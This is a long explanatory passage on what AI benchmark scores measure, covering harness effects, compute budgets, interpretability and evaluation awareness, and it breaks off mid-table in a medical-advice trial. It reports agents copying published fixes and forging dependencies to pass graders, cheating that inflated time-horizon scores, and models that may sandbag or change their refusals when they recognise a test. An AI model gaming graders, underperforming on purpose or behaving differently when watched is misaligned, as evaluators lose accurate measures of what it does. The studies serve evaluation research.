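If the aim is to rank models across many kinds of agent work, spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues then compared two ways of ranking models with the rankings on four outside benchmarks. Ranking by a plain average of the scores had a mean rank agreement of 0.463 with the outside rankings, while ranking by the estimated model effect, which adjusts for tasks and harnesses, had 0.789. This result is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

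### Large and small harness effects

Other experiments give different estimates of how much the harness matters. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite larger spreads from other researchers, including 23.8 points across six harnesses that ran the same pool of models and 27.4 points across five harnesses that ran a single model.

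In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks and ran three open models on the remaining 642, each in three harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent gives a model only the command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness 0.36%. The other 65% was unexplained.

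Liu and Han's own experiment also found small effects. They ran seven models through three unmodified harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code. Unlike most earlier researchers, they reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed, to see how much the results varied by chance. They used two separate parts of SWE-bench Verified, the 45 tasks that take people longest and a pool of 447 easier ones.

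Two runs in different harnesses disagreed on a median of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same as two runs in the same harness. No harness consistently scored highest. On the larger pool, where four of the models ran, the data ruled out differences of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses.

A 13% disagreement on 45 tasks is about six tasks. The scores are equal if each run passes three of those six, but differ by 13 points if one run passes them all. So swapping the harness could change the score even if it reversed no more outcomes than a rerun does, provided most reversals went the same way. Liu and Han therefore also tested the differences in pass rate, and two exceptions stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger pool. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the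 hard tasks across two runs.

### Why the studies disagree about size

Part of the conflict is statistical. Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks in one harness and 60% in another. Its overall success rate is 55%, so the variance of a single pass or fail is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Each harness is 0.05 from the average, so the variance between harnesses is 0.05², or 0.0025. A ten-point difference, enough to reorder most leaderboards, therefore explains only about 1% of the variance in outcomes.

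Differences between models account for only 2.65% of the variance in Dan and colleagues' split, yet one of their three models, Inkling, trailed the others by about 8 points on average. The harness's 0.29% likewise doesn't by itself show that the choice of harness hardly matters. For ranking models, the relevant figure is the interaction between model and harness divided by the variance among models, which is 0.36 / 2.65, or 0.14. In the formula for R, that ratio would allow a reliability of about 0.88 with one harness and unlimited tasks. This figure is rough because it comes from only three models and uses variances of pass and fail instead of log-odds. It is slightly above 0.841, the highest reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for ranking models.

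The models also scored near the top of the scale. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95.6% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for their scores to differ. Inkling, the weakest, went from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode. That is a shift of 0.72 in log-odds, which in the middle of the range would take a model from about 41% to 59%. The harness's share would probably have been larger on a benchmark that is harder for these models.

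The remaining 65%, which Dan and colleagues describe as run-to-run variation, also includes any consistent tendency of a harness to help with particular tasks, because each combination of model and harness had only one counted attempt per task. Hardy and colleagues think such tendencies are strong. They estimate an 84% probability that task-specific variation is larger across harnesses than across models.

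Liu and Han's reruns are evidence against this for coding. The tasks that only one harness solved differed from one run to the next, as would be expected by chance. Both findings can be right, because Hardy and colleagues tested web browsing, customer service and science as well as coding, and a specialised web harness may well open pages that a general one can't.

#### Fit between model and harness

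Averages over models can also hide opposite effects on individual models. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Each model attempted each task nine times per harness. The average score over models ranged only from 42.9% in the worst harness to 45.2% in the best, and *ShellBench* concludes in its abstract that harness choice had little effect.

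| Model | Pi | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 53.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% | 38.1% |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 42.9% |

The effect was large for some models. The score of Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, differed by 18 points between these two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4 points in Pi and trailed it by nearly 8 in Claude Code. All three OpenAI models had their lowest score in Claude Code, while five other models, two of them from DeepSeek, had their highest there. The choice of harness can therefore change which of two particular models scores higher, even though its expected effect on an unknown model's score is small.

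Training may explain some of the fit between a model and a harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in another, while models without that training varied far less. Companies that sell both a model and a harness have good reason to train the model for the harness, so this effect could well grow.

#### Connections, limits and noise

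An apparent harness effect can come from the adapter, the code that connects the harness to the benchmark. In the five-harness study with the 27.4-point spread, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, a gap about twice as wide as the spread. A harness may score low in such a study only because its adapter is incomplete.

Liu and Han traced OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B to its handling of long replies. The model's replies sometimes reached the maximum permitted length, and OpenCode did not let it continue. Dan and colleagues lost 13 runs because Pi and OpenCode supplied one version of a software component and the grader used another. A developer could repair faults like these in a day, and they are not evidence that one design is better than another.

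A score from a single run is noisy. In a study that Liu and Han cite, scores from ten runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Many published gains from harnesses are smaller than a dozen points, some are smaller than 5, and almost all come from a single run of each set-up.

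These results conflict less than they seem to. Switching between mature coding harnesses changes scores little on average, but by 8 points or more for some models. Scores change much more when a harness removes something the task requires, such as past reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. An agent in a coding task can reread the files and its own changes, but in a game without instructions, most of what it has learned exists only in its reasoning and notes. That would explain why memory matters so much more in such games, though nobody has yet tested the same memory settings on both kinds of task.

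### Access to the internet

A change in network access can alter what a benchmark measures. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the official solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these tasks. The 114 it no longer solved make up about 16% of the original benchmark. Liu and Han saw the same behaviour in their early runs, where DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked the agents' web access.

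The benchmark consists of old bugs, so their fixes have already been published, and an agent with web access can find them. Its score therefore overstates how well it would handle a new bug, although finding an existing fix may be the best thing an agent can do for a user who wants a bug fixed.

Blocking the network led some agents to cheat in other ways. When they could not download software that their patch needed, they forged a copy outside the patch, and the forgery passed a grader that ran in the agent's own workspace. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a clean copy of the project before testing it, so patches that rely on a forgery fail. The score therefore also depends on where the grader runs.

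### Prompt wording

Harnesses differ in their instructions as well as their tools. Claude Code adds a long text to every step, while mini-SWE-agent adds very little. Averaged over the four models on Liu and Han's larger task pool, the two harnesses differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. In theory, the difference in tools could cancel a benefit from the longer prompt, but the result doesn't support the idea that elaborate general instructions help current coding models much. Epoch AI likewise found a modest spread on GPQA-Diamond, from 74% to 80%, when it varied both prompt and temperature.

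Rewording the task may matter more, and its effect may depend on the harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment that reworded tasks without changing their meaning. The model that handled the rewording best in mini-SWE-agent was different from the one that did so in OpenCode. Results from testing robustness to wording in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

The effect is much larger when the new wording adds information. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac. If the system could not read an application's name, the hidden test required "Sample" for a folder called Sample.app, but the instruction didn't mention dropping ".app". Every system failed until the engineers added this to the instruction. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 such repairs. Every system they had tried on the old versions had failed 18 of the tasks, and after the repairs all the leading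 systems solved 15, so the old failures came from gaps between the instructions and the tests.

A requirement can also account for most failures when the instructions do state it. The restaurant task in ShellBench asks the agent to pick a venue and name the files that determined the budget and timing. In 531 attempts, agents chose the right restaurant 522 times but passed only 152 times. Another 331 attempts failed only because the agent did not name the required files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason in eight of nine attempts in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in one of nine in OpenClaw. A user who only wanted a restaurant would have seen almost no difference between the two. Because the task gives no partial credit, a difference in how the harness leads the model to write up its answer looks like a difference in planning ability in the scores.

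### Compute budget

Evaluators can also keep the model and the harness fixed and vary how much reasoning the model may do. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness, which repeatedly discarded the model's reasoning. In the Provider Adapter harness, which kept the reasoning, the score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. How much extra reasoning raises the score therefore depends on the harness.

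More reasoning effort did not always raise the score or the cost. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning and 17.5% with a little. ARC Prize spent $49,791 on the run with no extra reasoning and $26,098 on the run at maximum effort, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. When a benchmark allows many turns, a setting that makes each turn more expensive can reduce the total cost of the test.

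Developers sometimes test models at settings that customers cannot buy. TNW reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5% after launching Astra. The higher score reflects a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not sell. The lower score is a better guide to what a paying customer could do with the model, though the higher one may better indicate what OpenAI, or someone who stole the model, could do with it.

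Time limits mattered less in the one case where the data allow a check. Dan and colleagues gave every agent 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks, but the code it had written by then passed on 65 of them. If it had passed the other 13 with unlimited time, its score would have risen from 94.9% to 96.9%.

The harness affects how many attempts a fixed budget covers. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each task it solved in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, though its scores in the two were within 2 points. A user who can check the results could therefore afford roughly twice as many attempts in Pi. GLM-5.3 used about the same number of tokens in every harness. Liu and Han also found that the harness's effect on cost depends on the model. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for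 some models, but three to four times as much for another.

Only experiments can show what a larger budget does. In Dan and colleagues' records, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful run of the same system. The agents probably kept going because the task was hard for them, and stopping them earlier would probably not have made them succeed. But someone who had only those records could conclude instead that models do worse the more they write.

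## Evidence from inside models: how they solve items and whether they recognise a test

Changing the harness or the budget can show that a model's score changes, but not how the model reaches its answers. Two models with the same score may solve the items in different ways and then make different mistakes when the items change. A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. Researchers study both possibilities by tracing activity inside a model and by designing questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers reveals how the model solved them.

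### Two ways to add on a clock

The clearest case comes from tiny networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on a dial with 59 numbers. The networks learned to place the numbers around circles. Some then added the angles of the two numbers being added, a method the paper calls Clock. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers and worked out which slice of the circle it fell in, a method the paper calls Pizza.

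A network gives every candidate answer c a value and picks the highest. With a single circle, the values for inputs a and b are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between one number and the next. Both are highest when c is the correct sum. But the extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-number dial, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so the factor is the cosine of 90°, which is zero, and every answer gets the same value. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ.

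Pizza networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so a pair opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for certain differences between the inputs a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles scored 100%, and its errors with fewer circles did not depend on the difference between the inputs. Both kinds of network learn the task, so an ordinary test would reveal little about where each is fragile.

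Later papers dispute that these are two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the Pizza network's internal representation of the numbers is a flattened version of a doughnut-shaped surface common to both designs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. Whether two models use the same method therefore depends on how detailed the comparison is. For interpreting a score, the useful level of detail is the one that shows whether the models fail differently, and the experiment with the circles found a difference at that level.

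### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Language models are far larger, and researchers can rarely write down the algorithm a model uses. But they can estimate which internal units contribute to an answer and check whether the same units contribute in another version of the task. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. Each model solved 2,000 problems such as 44 + 22, once in digits and once in words in each of three languages.

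| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the units used for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

To find the relevant units, de Varda and colleagues paired each problem with its opposite, here 44 − 22, and estimated how much each unit pushed the model towards one answer over the other. They called the top 1% of units the model's circuit for that format. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units they share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. An overlap of 0.145 means that the circuits for digits and for English words share about a quarter of their units, compared with roughly 1% expected by chance.

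The models with more overlap also did better on English problems (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish ones (0.58), but the trend for Italian was not significant. The same pattern held for individual problems, though the method predicts failure better than success. Answers were almost always wrong when a worded problem barely engaged the digit circuit, and more often right, but still uncertain, when it did engage the circuit.

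These were base models, which have had no training as assistants, and they saw one worked example per format. Current assistants that reason before they answer would surely do better on such sums. But the general problem also occurs outside arithmetic. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task, and for some pairs, neither variant's circuit explained the behaviour on the other. A benchmark with only one variant would not reveal this.

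### Checking the mechanism as well as the answer

If it matters how a model reaches an answer, evaluators could score its method. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose this in *Beyond Accuracy* for tasks with one clearly intended method. They trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into database queries. The requests used synonyms for the column names, so the intended method was to look up the real names in a description of the database. Only one copy had that description during training.

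The mechanism check used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one column name. To pass, a model had to change its preferred answer when the name changed, and restoring the original internal activity at a single layer had to undo at least 90% of that change. The same layer had to work across examples.

| Measure | Trained and tested with the description | Trained and tested without it |
|---|---|---|
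| Table and column names correct | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| Whole query correct | 94.0% | 72.1% |
| Mechanism check passed | 76% | 59% |

Habibi and colleagues rightly warn that the 93.5% in the first row looks like competence, when the model had only learned which synonyms tend to go together. But the second row, an ordinary accuracy measure, separates the two models by 22 points, while the mechanism check separates them by only 17. The copy trained without descriptions also passed the check 59% of the time, though it could not have learned the lookup. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the intended method. A simpler behavioural test was more revealing in this case. When given the description at test time, the copy trained without it got only 10.4% of whole queries right.

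### Defining a concept and using it

Another approach does not examine the model's internals, but looks for combinations of answers that no competent person would give. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start with why exams work for people. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways, so a few questions are enough to detect a misunderstanding. For example, somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

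The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. Formally, an interpretation f marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A minimal set S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S also agrees with it everywhere else. This guarantee covers only human interpretations, so a model might classify every example in S correctly and still misclassify others, which the paper calls potemkin understanding. Measurement invariance would then fail, because the same answers would indicate different levels of understanding in people and in models.

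Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, generate new ones and edit incomplete ones. The table shows the share of wrong answers on these tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

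| Task | All seven models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The paper reports 55% for classification because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing between two options gives a rate of 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers and halves all three rates to undo it. But according to the paper's caption, only the classification rates were doubled, so the 40% figures should not be halved.

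The post's better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions for exams and then fail to apply them, so a correct definition may not be a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues answer part of this. When they simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, performance on further questions improved only modestly. They also show errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. But these are striking examples they selected, and they don't show how a group of people would perform on the same test.

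The missing baseline matters for the claim that the failures are unlike human ones. It matters less to a user who wants to know whether good definitions predict good use, since for these models they did not predict it well. The gap alone does not prove a lack of understanding, because generating an example may be harder than giving a definition. An item response model would fit success rates of 94.2% and 60% by making the second kind of item about 2.4 log-odds units harder, with no change in the AI model's ability.

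When a model contradicts itself, the difficulty of the task is a poor explanation for its failure. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't. To measure such contradictions, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. The two responses disagreed in about 11% of cases overall, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

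In another test, models wrote new questions related to MMLU items they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. The grade was wrong about 31% of the time. The paper treats its rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because when an answer and its grade conflict, one of them must be wrong. But this counts every slip as a misunderstanding, and people who understand a concept also slip. The critical post also points out the odd result that reasoning models were more coherent about their own examples but no better on this test.

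All seven models in the main experiment are several generations old, so its rates can't be assumed to hold for current ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested newer models on deliberately falsified definitions. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both accepted the false version in 78 cases where at least one model without reasoning rejected it. Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory, even though its own reasoning supplied the missing element. This looks more like charitable reading than ignorance of the concept. It would still be a fault in a proofreader, and it would lower a score that readers might take as a measure of knowledge.

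*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that concluding from one kind of failure that a model lacks an ability means assuming that abilities are either fully present or absent. If abilities come in degrees, a model can understand rhyme well enough to judge it but not well enough to produce it reliably.

### Supplying and corrupting prerequisites

Many tasks have steps that depend on earlier ones, and a wrong final answer does not show which step failed. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) presents CADET, a benchmark for finding the faulty step by experiment. It splits ten image and video tasks into 46 smaller ones and records which depend on which. For example, a model may have to judge the camera's viewpoint before it can put several pictures of a scene in order. For each step, the evaluator can give the model the correct answer in the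 prompt, give it a plausible wrong one, or leave it to work out the answer.

If a model gets the final answer right once it is given the correct prerequisites, its error came from an earlier step. A model that still gets the answer wrong probably lacks the ability that the last step requires. Across 12 leading models, accuracy on tasks that Hu and colleagues class as cognitive rose from 0.41 to 0.72 with correct prerequisites, which removed over half of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, nearly three quarters of the errors remained. Much of the models' apparent weakness on cognitive tasks, where their raw scores were lowest, came from misperceiving the scene.

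The same method can rank the prerequisites. One measure, the S-Score, is the share of failures that a single correct prerequisite repairs:

S = (success with the prerequisite − unaided success) / (1 − unaided success).

In one task, supplying a single step raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so S is 0.38/0.73, or 0.52. When tested on each step separately, the models did worst on a different one, so an evaluator who compared only those accuracies would have blamed the wrong step. On average, supplying the most important prerequisite alone gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them.

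Wrong prerequisites lowered scores on perception and spatial tasks, as expected, but raised the scores of 10 of the 12 models on cognitive tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that even a false intermediate answer can guide a model's reasoning, perhaps by showing it which steps to consider. If so, part of the rise from 0.41 to 0.72 came from seeing the steps rather than from having correct answers to them. The 0.72 would then overstate what better perception alone could achieve, because it includes help with planning. The results also depend on how the researchers divided the task into steps, since a model that solves it another way may not need those steps.

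### Why there is no correction factor yet

Studies of a model's internals can't supply a single number by which to multiply a benchmark score, because the right correction depends on the user's mix of problems. De Varda and colleagues found median accuracies of 87.4% on sums in digits and 36.4% on sums in English words. A model with those accuracies would solve about 82% of a user's sums if a tenth of them were in words, and about 62% if half were. Once an evaluator has measured accuracy on worded problems, the internal evidence adds nothing to this calculation.

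Internal evidence would help more if it could predict accuracy on untested problems, but so far it does so only modestly well. De Varda and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, use of the digit circuit explained 11.0% of the variation in whether English items were solved, while the model's uncertainty about its next token explained 11.9%. Uncertainty was clearly the better predictor in Spanish and Italian, and it is much easier to measure. De Varda and colleagues add that they have no theory of why their method works or when it should fail, so it would be risky to assume the relation holds for another task.

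The methods for identifying circuits are in doubt. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the network and see whether the circuit still produces the model's behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this replacement changes the conditions in which the circuit operates, which can lead the test to rank a worse circuit above a better one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that there are still no widely accepted standards for evaluating such methods. A more modest aim is to find out whether two models work alike, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate this without explaining either model. Such an estimate could at least show when two models with equal scores may not generalise equally well.

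For now, this work mainly helps evaluators decide where to test next. For example, a small overlap between the circuits for digits and for Italian words is a good reason to write some test items in Italian.

### Recognising a test when asked

A model's method can also change depending on what it infers about its situation. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have looked for it in the model's internal activity, in remarks in its output, and in changes in its behaviour or score. Evidence of one is often taken for evidence of another, but a model's internal activity can reflect that a prompt looks like a test when its output doesn't mention this, and its output can mention it without any change in behaviour.

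The simplest way to test whether a model recognises an evaluation is to show it a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from evaluations. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. Each model's result is an AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6.

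Recognition scores also depend on context. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations that the same models had taken part in. None of these came from a test, so the judgements should not have depended on which model wrote the replies, but this explained 11.25% of their variance. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A model can therefore seem better at recognising tests because of which model's conversations the tests are compared with. The choice of questions also affects the scores. A fixed set understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model.

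Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran a similar test on 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07.

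Much of this ability turned out to be recognition of format. Benchmark questions usually have a distinctive format, so Nayan and colleagues varied format and purpose independently, including real requests written like benchmark questions and tests written casually. On these prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Gemma labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, including the real requests. Such a model would still recognise most existing benchmarks, but evaluators could prevent this by rewriting the prompts.

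### Internal signals and spoken remarks

Asking a model about tests may put the idea into its context. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, therefore looked for a signal they could detect without asking. They gave six open models 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in internal activity between the two to define a direction, then measured how far the activity on other prompts lay along it.

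At the best layer of each model, this measure separated real chats from items in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. At some other layers, the separation was worse than chance. Real chats and MASK items also differ in subject and style, so the measure may partly reflect those differences, as the recognition results did. In the models Nayan and colleagues examined, similar measures kept an AUROC above 0.98 after rewrites that made the models' stated classifications worse than chance. This is some evidence that the signal is not purely superficial.

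The models hardly ever mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers per model to MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate each for signs of test awareness. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers showed none, and no more than 0.2% contained explicit remarks or signs of strategic adaptation. The internal signal did not predict which prompts would produce a remark either. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted remarks as well or better.

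When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activity of four models towards the "evaluator" side, the models talked about tests more, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But the researchers built this direction from the words "AI evaluator", so amplifying it may only bring up the topic of evaluation. The experiment does not establish that models use this signal when nobody amplifies it.

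Remarks about being tested are much more common in some other models and tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that spoken awareness rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested. A low rate of remarks is still weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test, since models without a reasoning stage make such remarks in under 1% of cases.

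### Changes in behaviour

Researchers can check whether recognition matters by giving a model the same request with and without a sign that it is a test. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, put short notes before 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, in English and five Indian languages, and gave them to four open models. The table shows how much more often the models refused with a note than without one, in percentage points.

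| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| This is a scored safety evaluation (as a machine-readable tag) | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a scored safety evaluation (in plain words) | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The first two notes both mention logging, so the 4.6-point difference between them comes from the safety review. Under the plainest note, refusals of harmful requests rose in every model and every language. In English, they rose by 10.6 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.1 points.

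These notes tell the model about the test, though, and the words "safety evaluation" may act as an instruction to be careful. Nayan and colleagues found support for this explanation when they gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with several framings. A note that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and a note that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If models behaved well only for tests, the second note should have raised compliance. Both notes may make the request seem more serious.

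The effects also varied widely between models. Of 140 comparisons between a framing and the plain request, 21 were statistically significant. One model, Qwen2-7B, complied 30 percentage points more often when the request was described as hypothetical. In a separate experiment, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model clearly refused 16.5% of requests framed as real and 10.7% of the same requests framed as hypothetical. Its rate of clear compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because it mostly replaced the refusals with ambiguous answers. A benchmark that counts refusals would therefore show a much larger decline in safety than one that counts compliance.

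According to Garg and colleagues, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found in *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour* that spoken awareness of a test has little effect on what models do. This is compatible with the large effects of notes, because every model reads a note at the start of its prompt, whereas a remark in the output may have no bearing on the decision. Nayan and colleagues found that their measures of awareness were mostly unrelated, with only one of 15 correlations significant. A model's skill at spotting tests therefore doesn't necessarily make its safety results misleading.

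### Safety scores and capability scores

On a benchmark that reports the share of harmful requests refused, a change in refusals changes the score. The error in published scores is harder to estimate, because models are not usually told that they are taking a benchmark. If a model recognised 30% of the items as a test, and recognition had the same effect as Garg and colleagues' plainest note, its score would be too high by 0.3 × 13.8, or about 4 points. Both assumptions are uncertain, and the second probably overstates the effect if the note works partly as an instruction.

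Recognising a test seems to affect capability scores less than safety scores. According to Garg and colleagues, *Decomposing and measuring evaluation awareness*, a 2026 paper by Changling Li and colleagues, found that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. A plausible reason is that noticing a test can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise have granted, but cannot make it solve a problem beyond its ability. Refusals could still lower a capability score slightly. If a model normally solves 70% of items and a test cue makes it refuse another 1.1% of items at random, matching the increase in refusals of harmless requests in English, its score falls by roughly 0.8 points. Scores from reruns of a single coding set-up can differ by more than that.

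Recognising a test could still distort a capability score in other ways. A model might score too low by deliberately underperforming, or too high by exploiting its knowledge that a program is grading the result. The wide spread in METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can affect a score, although nobody has shown that the model cheated because it recognised a test.

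The experiments by Garg, Nayan, Heidari and their colleagues measured refusals, remarks and internal signals, so they cannot show how large these effects are. An evaluator could test this directly with few resources by running one coding benchmark with and without Garg and colleagues' notes, repeating each version often enough to distinguish any difference in scores from chance.

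## Randomized trials in which people use the model

Harnesses, budgets and signs of a test all change what a model does by itself. But most people use a model by describing a problem, reading the reply and deciding what to do, and most benchmarks leave that person out. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a model and compare the two groups. They call the gain from access uplift:

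uplift = average result with access − average result without access.

Participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. If the difference in their results is too large to be luck, it is probably due to access to the model.

Uplift is the difference between the average scores of people with and without the model, so it can differ greatly from the model's own score. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems alone. If people without it also solve 90%, it can add at most 10 points. If people solve 30% both with and without it, because they leave out key facts or distrust good answers, the uplift is zero. A weaker model that solves 50% alone could raise the same people from 30% to 45%. Uplift therefore depends on the model, the users, the task and what the control group may use instead.

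### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial that compared models alone with people who used them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

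The study randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or, in the control group, no model. Each participant answered up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The table shows how often each model named at least one condition from the doctors' list.

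| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
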